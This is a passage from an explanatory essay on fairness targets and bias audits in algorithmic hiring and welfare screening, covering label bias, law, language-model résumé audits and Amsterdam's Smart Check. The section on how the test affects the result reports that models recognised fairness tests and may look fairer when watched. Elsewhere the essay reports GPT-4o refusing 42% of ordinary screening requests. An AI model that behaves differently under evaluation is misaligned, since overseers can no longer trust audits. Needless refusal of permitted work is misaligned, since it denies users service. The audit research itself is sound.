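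Even this range is too narrow for a single company, because it only reflects chance in one experiment. For ethnicity in hiring, the pooled studies gave a range of 0.37 to 1.18 for the ratio a new experiment would find. With a recorded rate of 21%, the corrected rate could be from 18% to 57%. Unless the company has evidence about its own managers, it shouldn't divide anyone's score by a published ratio.

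But equal opportunity doesn't require a value for r. The company only needs reason to think that managers overlooked suitable minority applicants more often than suitable majority ones, and that they did so fairly evenly. Field experiments are good evidence for the first claim, at least for employers in general, and experiments that vary CV quality can test the second. Premise 4 is therefore most defensible as a claim about the kind of error. A survey can give a company a reason to prefer equal opportunity to equalized odds, but it will seldom be precise enough to justify demographic parity as a correction for label bias.

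### Real gaps with unjust causes

Suppose the labels are right and minority applicants would sell less in their first year because earlier employers denied them experience. Equal opportunity would not correct this gap.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, divide fairness metrics into bias-preserving and bias-transforming ones. A metric is bias-preserving if a model that reproduces the labels perfectly will always satisfy it. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration are bias-preserving, and all take the recorded outcomes as the standard. A metric is bias-transforming if such a model can fail it, as with demographic parity. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU equality law aims to change unequal conditions as well as to avoid making them worse, so an organisation that uses a bias-preserving metric in an area with a history of inequality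 should have to justify that choice.

There are good arguments against making the algorithm correct the gap. The correction comes after applicants have already missed out on experience or schooling, and someone hired without the necessary skills may fail at the job. It also applies to whole groups, so a minority applicant from a rich family could benefit, while a majority applicant who went to the same bad school as most minority applicants would not. And it disadvantages the other applicants for this job, who may have had no part in the injustice. Training, outreach or better schools would address the cause more directly, and an elected government has a better claim than a software team to decide who should bear the burden.

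These arguments are weaker when the skill is easy to learn. If new staff catch up after three months of training, first-year sales are a poor label for a job that people hold for ten years, and the company should change the label before it considers demographic parity. The arguments are also weaker when no one else will act, because each employer that requires experience makes it harder for the next cohort to get any.

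Friedler and colleagues take up the economist John Roemer's question of when in life society should equalize opportunities, and after what point people should be held responsible for their own choices. Many people would give different answers for a school, a traineeship and a post as a surgeon. The domain therefore matters to the choice of fairness target for moral reasons, as well as because measured discrimination differs between domains.

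A survey can still inform this choice, because evidence of discrimination in schools or at earlier employers would show that the gap has an unjust cause, which the gap alone can't establish. But such evidence can't show that this company, rather than someone else, should make up for the injustice. Premise 4 fails here, because two people could agree on every finding and still choose different targets.

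### Limits in American and European law

In the United States, disparate impact law comes closest to a rule about fairness targets. An employer can defend an unequal selection rate as a business necessity. But Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a rejected applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that serves the need equally well with a smaller disparity.

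This rule matters for machine learning because many models can be equally accurate on average and still select different people. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the best alternative is computationally intractable in general, but argue that this is unlikely to be prohibitive in practice. In some of their tests, simply training many random variants reduced the disparity on new data without any loss to the company. A company can therefore often move towards demographic parity without giving anything up.

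Laufer and colleagues set aside the possibility that the labels are wrong. If they are wrong, a fairer model can look less accurate than it is. In the example with the best CVs, a model that accepts those applicants from group B is right 70% of the time, but appears to be right 49% of the time when checked against the records. Evidence of label bias could help a company or an applicant argue that the comparison is unfair.

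In April 2025, the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give its enforcement a low priority. But an executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue.

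The same 1991 act forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a court counted the ranking model as such a test, dividing minority applicants' scores by 0.70 would probably be illegal, however good the evidence for 0.70. Applying Blum and Stangl's theorem could be illegal for the same reason, because it may require a separate rule for each group. An American company takes less legal risk if it improves its labels, or if it compares several equally accurate models that don't use group membership and chooses the one with the least unequal results.

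European law does not prescribe a single fairness target either. Barr and colleagues note that the AI Act requires documentation for high-risk systems to report how the systems perform for specific groups, but gives developers little guidance on how to do so. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) explain that courts judge each case in context, and that direct discrimination is much harder to justify than indirect discrimination.

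A plain demographic parity test doesn't allow for justified differences between groups, so Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues also examine conditional demographic disparity, which compares people who share some legitimate characteristic. Suppose a company accepts half of all experienced applicants and 10% of inexperienced ones, whatever their group. Of 400 minority applicants, 80 are experienced, and of 1,600 majority applicants, 720 are. The company then accepts 18% of the minority and 28% of the majority, but there is no disparity among applicants with the same level of experience. Whether this justifies the overall gap depends on whether the job really needs experience. The measure can also miss an injustice if the minority has less experience because of discrimination.

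The EU allows positive action for disadvantaged groups, within limits. In *Marschall* (1997), its Court of Justice accepted a rule that preferred equally qualified women in posts where they were underrepresented, because the employer still had to consider each candidate individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that could give a post to a less qualified candidate. A ranking model that enforced demographic parity automatically, regardless of applicants' qualifications, would be hard to defend under these rulings.

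### Which targets people prefer

If evidence and law allow several targets, a company could ask the public. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States. Participants read short explanations of demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and "quantitative parity", which means accepting the same number of people from each group however many apply. They then chose which was most appropriate for hiring, a student art prize and an employee award.

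The choice of fairness target depended more on country than on gender or religion. Equal opportunity was the most common choice in Japan and the United States, quantitative parity in France, and equalized odds in China, although the Chinese answers varied with the scenario. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that affirmative action in France has made people there familiar with the idea of equal numbers. They also consider that quantitative parity is the easiest of the four targets to understand, and that people answering at random may have picked it because it was listed first.

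Many participants didn't understand the options. The analysis includes the 1,533 of 4,000 who answered at least half of the comprehension questions correctly, just 241 of them in France. Only 30% to 40% of the 1,533 chose the same target in all three scenarios.

Even a perfect survey of preferences would measure which results people would like, not how employers treat applicants. The hiring scenario defined a qualified applicant as one who would achieve high sales after a year, so the participants could take the labels as correct, and their answers can't show whether a real company's labels are biased. A French preference for equal numbers would not make quantitative parity sensible for a minority that sends in a tenth of the applications, because it would give that minority half of the places.

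People's preferences are more relevant when the labels are accurate and the gap has an unjust cause, because the choice is then about values. A works council or public consultation could reasonably decide how far a company should go to reduce the gap, provided the people consulted have first seen the evidence on how it arose.

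## Testing a system against the survey evidence

Premise 5 is that past human discrimination is a guide to what a system will do. This held at St George's, where the automated screener repeated the bias of the human screeners it had learned from. But recent tests of language models, and a welfare model that Amsterdam built and then dropped, suggest that the premise holds for some grounds and fails for others. If so, a company can't always predict its model's faults from hiring experiments before building it.

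### Baseline, checklist and prediction

Even if premise 5 fails, survey evidence can supply a human baseline, the level of discrimination that a system should improve on. Suppose a survey finds that local recruiters reply to minority applicants 0.70 times as often as to equally qualified majority applicants. A company can run the survey's fictitious applications through its hiring model. If the model's ratio is 0.90, the model treats minority applicants better than recruiters do, though still not equally. The company has to run the test rather than assume an improvement. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, consider it an open question whether algorithmic hiring can be less biased than the methods it replaces.

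The evidence also gives the company a list of groups to test first. The company needs Premise 5 only when it uses the evidence to predict which group its model will disadvantage. If it trusts the prediction, it can run a one-sided test, which looks for a gap only in the predicted direction. A gap then counts as significant at 1.64 standard errors instead of 1.96, so the company needs fewer applications. But if the model favours the group that employers penalise, the test will miss the gap, however large it is.

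### Résumé audits of language models

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns from huge amounts of text to answer requests in words. An employer can give it a job advertisement and a CV and ask whether to interview the applicant. Researchers audit these models much as they test employers, but they can send the models tens of thousands of applications at little cost.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) followed the design that Kline, Rose and Walters had used on large American employers. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. Each of 14 models acted as a hiring manager and answered yes or no to every applicant. Thirteen of the models also judged pairs that differed in gender.

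GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave white names a positive response 2.1 percentage points more often than Black names, about the same gap as Kline and his co-authors found among employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names (seven after correcting for the number of tests). Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women. The table shows positive response ratios for some of these results, calculated from the published rates and gaps.

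| Model | Released | Said yes (race test) | Black names / white names | Women / men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | 1.01 | 1.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 1.02 | 1.01 |

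Most of these ratios are much closer to 1 than those for human employers. Even GPT-3.5-turbo's ratio was 0.98, because it accepted almost everyone. The gap is larger in rejections, because it turned down Black names about a quarter more often. The change of direction over time also depends on a single model from 2023.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared models directly with results pooled from field experiments on employers. They tested 29 models on 177 occupations, stating each applicant's race, gender and disability outright. The model figures below cover only the 20 models that had finished their training.

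| Comparison | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Black with white applicants | 32% fewer favourable replies | 9% more |
| Disabled with non-disabled applicants | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |
| Women with men | 4% more | 13% more |

The human penalties here are larger than the estimates Lippens corrected for publication bias. Using the corrected estimates would narrow the difference between employers and models but not reverse it.

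In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. All ten matched the human pattern on age, choosing applicants over 45 less often than those under 35, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. The models tended to favour Black and female applicants.

The hiring experiments therefore correctly predict the direction of these models' bias for age and, on average, for disability, but not for race. For gender, the models tend to exaggerate a small advantage for women. Other audits found similar results for gender and disability. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025), models chose applicants who declared no disability more often than those who declared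 one.

The preference for women also appears in tests with Japanese CVs, although local evidence suggests bias against women. Women hold about 11% of managerial posts in Japan, and in a 2023 survey nearly a third of recent job seekers reported gender discrimination in hiring. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format under male and female names. Female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the difference was significant for four of the five models. The effect is small, and neither the share of managers nor the job seekers' reports isolates how employers treat women. Still, a developer who tested only for bias against women would have missed this preference.

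Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference. Hiding the name removed almost all of the effect, but GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests.

### Where the preferences come from

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, it learns from a vast collection of text, and in post-training, it learns from selected examples how its developers want it to behave. If models simply absorbed discrimination from what people write, the discrimination should already be visible after pre-training.

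Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after post-training. Before post-training, race, gender and disability had only small effects. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black applicants about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled applicants about two and a half times as large. In the one model family with fully open training data, the safety examples mentioned disability less often than race or gender, and were much less likely to include arguments for disabled people's equality. This may explain why disabled applicants didn't benefit, but the evidence comes from only one model family.

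Bone and colleagues also found that post-training lowered older applicants' chances by 3.6 percentage points on average, with eight of the ten models moving in that direction. The average shift towards Black applicants was smaller and came almost entirely from two models, so a general effect on race is less certain. In both studies, post-training also made the models' choices depend much more on qualifications. A company therefore can't avoid the problem by using a model without post-training, because that model would be bad at choosing staff.

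Hiring experiments contain no information about the examples a developer chooses for post-training, so premise 5 has little support for these models. It is more likely to hold for a model trained on one organisation's own decisions.

The human baseline for a language model should also include how discrimination varies between employers, since someone whom one company rejects may hear back from another. If many companies use similar models, they may all reject the same person. Bone and colleagues counted applicants whom at least nine of the ten models would usually reject in favour of a rival. Post-training raised their share from 5.6% to 17.3%, with 20.1% among older applicants and 14.5% among younger ones. A company that only compares its own model with the average recruiter won't detect that other companies' models reject the same people.

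### How the test affects the result

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In hiring, lending and medical triage, the models rated applicants, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from 0.5 points against Black applicants to 0.2 points in their favour.

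This seems to conflict with the 9% advantage for Black applicants, but the two studies used different models and signalled race differently. Vohra and Ravikiran used only names, and they cite earlier work in which models responded more favourably to an explicit statement of race than to an indirect signal. A company should therefore test the signals in its real applications.

Models can also detect that they are being tested. When all four applicants had the same CV, the models always ranked them equally. When asked the purpose of the request, their answers identified it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. That share fell to 2% when the researchers hid the comparison among CVs of different quality. As in the disability experiments with human participants, an obvious test may make a model look fairer than it is.

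A badly designed test can also show a bias that isn't there. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, asked nine models to compare CVs with different ethnic cues. When the models had to pick a winner, the selection ratio against Anglo applicants was 0.39, worse than the average for any ground in the human experiments. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time. The forced choices mostly reflected which CV came first and how complete each one looked.

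The wording of the job advertisement can also affect scores. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models gave women an average of 6.7 out of 10 when the advertisement used "agentic" language, which stresses qualities like leadership, and 7.5 when it used "communal" language, which stresses qualities like warmth. Men's scores didn't change. An audit that used only communal advertisements would miss women's lower scores under agentic language.

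### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check is a fairer test of premise 5, because the city trained it on about 3,400 of its own past welfare investigations. Caseworkers read each application for benefits and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city designed Smart Check to take over this initial screening. It calculated a risk score from 15 variables, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age.

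Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model's code and had the city run further tests. The city had checked the model for bias by characteristics such as nationality, gender and age, but it set out to correct only the bias against people with a migration background. It had good reason to focus on them. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Dutch government had recently made false accusations of childcare benefit fraud against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

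That scandal also involved parents, and Amsterdam's older scorecard counted parenthood as a risk factor, but the city never checked whether Smart Check treated parents differently. The journalists did, and found that it was more likely to flag parents wrongly. A systematic search of the Dutch evidence would probably have put parenthood on the list of attributes to test.

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose as its fairness target an equal "false positive share", the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. The original model's results show that this choice made a large difference.

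| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city's target is also weaker than equal false positive rates, because

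false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data, and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants, were worth investigating. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still have been more likely to face an investigation, with a false positive rate of 34% compared with 26% for Dutch applicants.

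### The bias reverses

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do. The caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern.

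So the premise failed even for a model trained on the results of the caseworkers' own decisions, possibly because the training data covered only people who had already been investigated. If caseworkers were too quick to suspect Dutch applicants, many of those investigations would find nothing, and Dutch applicants would look safer in the records than they should. The base rates of 47% and 60% fit this explanation, but they also fit a real difference between the groups.

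The city then reweighted the training data. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating. If the 40 Western applicants worth investigating and the 40 non-Western applicants not worth investigating each count as 1.25 people, and everyone else counts as 0.83, both groups have a base rate of 50% in the weighted data. In Amsterdam, reweighting of this kind made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, but it also widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city wasn't measuring.

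In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also flagged more people than the city had intended. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a threshold that suited the training data was probably too low for live applications. A low threshold doesn't explain why the bias reversed.

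The accounts of the pilot disagree. Lighthouse Reports says that the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. Openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform on the city's projects, reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

The pilot's small size could explain why the city called the analysis inconclusive despite a 22% gap. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. That would mean 80 men and 98 women were wrongly flagged, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would run from 0.93 to 1.62, which includes 1, the value for equal rates. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the interval would run from 1.01 to 1.47, which just excludes 1. So the reversal could be partly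 chance, but the city also had no good evidence that the model was fair.

The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The city then went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, the project's former data scientist, told the journalists that this also meant choosing a biased process. He has a point, but the city couldn't know which process was worse. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

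### Differences between places and years

Amsterdam's model behaved differently on old and new applications, and moving a model to another place can have similar effects. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt, Miller and Schmidt built new datasets from American census surveys to replace the 1994 Adult dataset. The new data cover every state and several years. Gaps between groups varied considerably from state to state, and models trained in one state gave unpredictable results when tested in another. A fairness test in California is therefore weak evidence of how fair the same model would be in Texas.

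They also showed that fairness results on Adult depend on its income threshold of $50,000, which 11% of the women in the data exceed, compared with 30% of the men. Researchers still use Adult. For example, Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, uses it to test a new method for auditing hiring software.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 records of candidates whom Barcelona's public employment agency considered for vacancies between 2017 and 2022. Staff searched for candidates on a commercial platform and then drew up shortlists. Over those five years, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3.

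The gap in percentage points shrank partly because the overall shortlisting rate fell, from about 18% to 9%. If there were equal numbers of men and women, the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from about 0.69 to about 0.87, which is a clear improvement but a smaller one than the change in the gap. The records don't include qualifications, so neither the gap nor the ratio isolates discrimination.

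The agency's overall results also hid a gap between men and women in some jobs. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men, although its overall figures looked fair, with women making up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The records included nobody aged 55 or over, though people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Comparing success rates by age couldn't reveal this, because the comparison needs candidates in each group. Hiring experiments had already shown that age was a ground to examine, which is a reason to ask why older candidates were missing.

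### Testing in practice

These cases suggest four rules for the company with 2,000 applications.

1. **Test attributes that the surveys did not flag.** The company should also test in both directions. Otherwise it would miss a preference for women, or a penalty for parents like the one in Amsterdam.

2. **Measure on live cases.** The company can let the model score new applications for a few months while recruiters decide without seeing the scores. Equal results on old applications are not enough, as Amsterdam found.

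3. **Compare the model with the decisions it would replace.** Both should judge the same applications. The company should then have independent assessors review a random sample, including applicants whom both rejected, because otherwise nobody will find out which good applicants they missed.

4. **Repeat the evidence when conditions change.** A new model version, a new prompt or a new style of job advertisement calls for another audit with fictitious applications, which is cheap. A change in the labour market or the law calls for new evidence about employers.

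The company could reasonably run a new labour-market survey when unemployment rises two percentage points above its balanced rate. At the rate Lippens found for ethnic minorities in western Europe, that rise would lower a ratio of 0.70 to about 0.61, which is a larger change than the typical chance error in an experiment with 2,000 applications.

A new law is a reason to repeat the survey, because it can change how employers behave or which groups and targets the company may use. The spread of AI screening is another. Once many employers use models to screen applications, a correspondence experiment measures the models' decisions as well as people's, and older results may no longer describe the labour market.

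### Why not audit everything?

Surveys can still help a company design its tests, even if it also has to test attributes that they didn't flag. The case for skipping the surveys and testing every group is strongest for language models, because researchers can generate as many fictitious applications as they need. But they still have to choose names, conditions and job advertisements, and evidence about employers and applicants helps them choose realistic ones.

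An audit that uses real applicants is limited by how many there are. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that comparing each group's figure with a fixed threshold causes false alarms in small groups and can miss real gaps in large ones. He proposes tests that adapt to group size and include the smallest gap they could detect. The company can then see where it has too little data, but it would still need more applicants to detect smaller gaps.

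Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. The five attributes in the earlier example gave 120 combinations. If a company tests each at the usual 5% level, about six will look unfair by chance even if the model treats everyone equally. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 120 tests, a gap must then exceed about 3.5 standard errors to count, compared with 2.7 for seven tests chosen in advance. The company would need about 50% more applicants in each group to detect the same gap as reliably as with seven tests.

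Evaluators can use survey evidence to choose which seven tests to run first, then test the other combinations later on new applicants. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tested AI agents in hiring, lending and triage, illustrates the problem with running many tests at once. Only four of its 34 results remained significant after correction, and *AgentFairBench* notes that a larger replication could show that its sample was too small.

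More data cannot fix biased labels, because an audit that relies on the recorded outcomes also includes the managers' mistakes. Asking experts to check the labels helps, but they don't always agree. In *AgentFairBench*, experts agreed with 88% of the hiring labels but only 67% of the triage labels.

Swapping the names on applications needs no labels, but it only tests whether the model reacts to the name. Suppose the model has learned from managers to mark down foreign degrees unfairly. Both versions of an application would contain the same degree, so the model would treat them equally and pass the test. To find the problem, researchers would have to send employers matched applications that differ only in where the degree comes from, and check whether people with foreign degrees do worse in the job.
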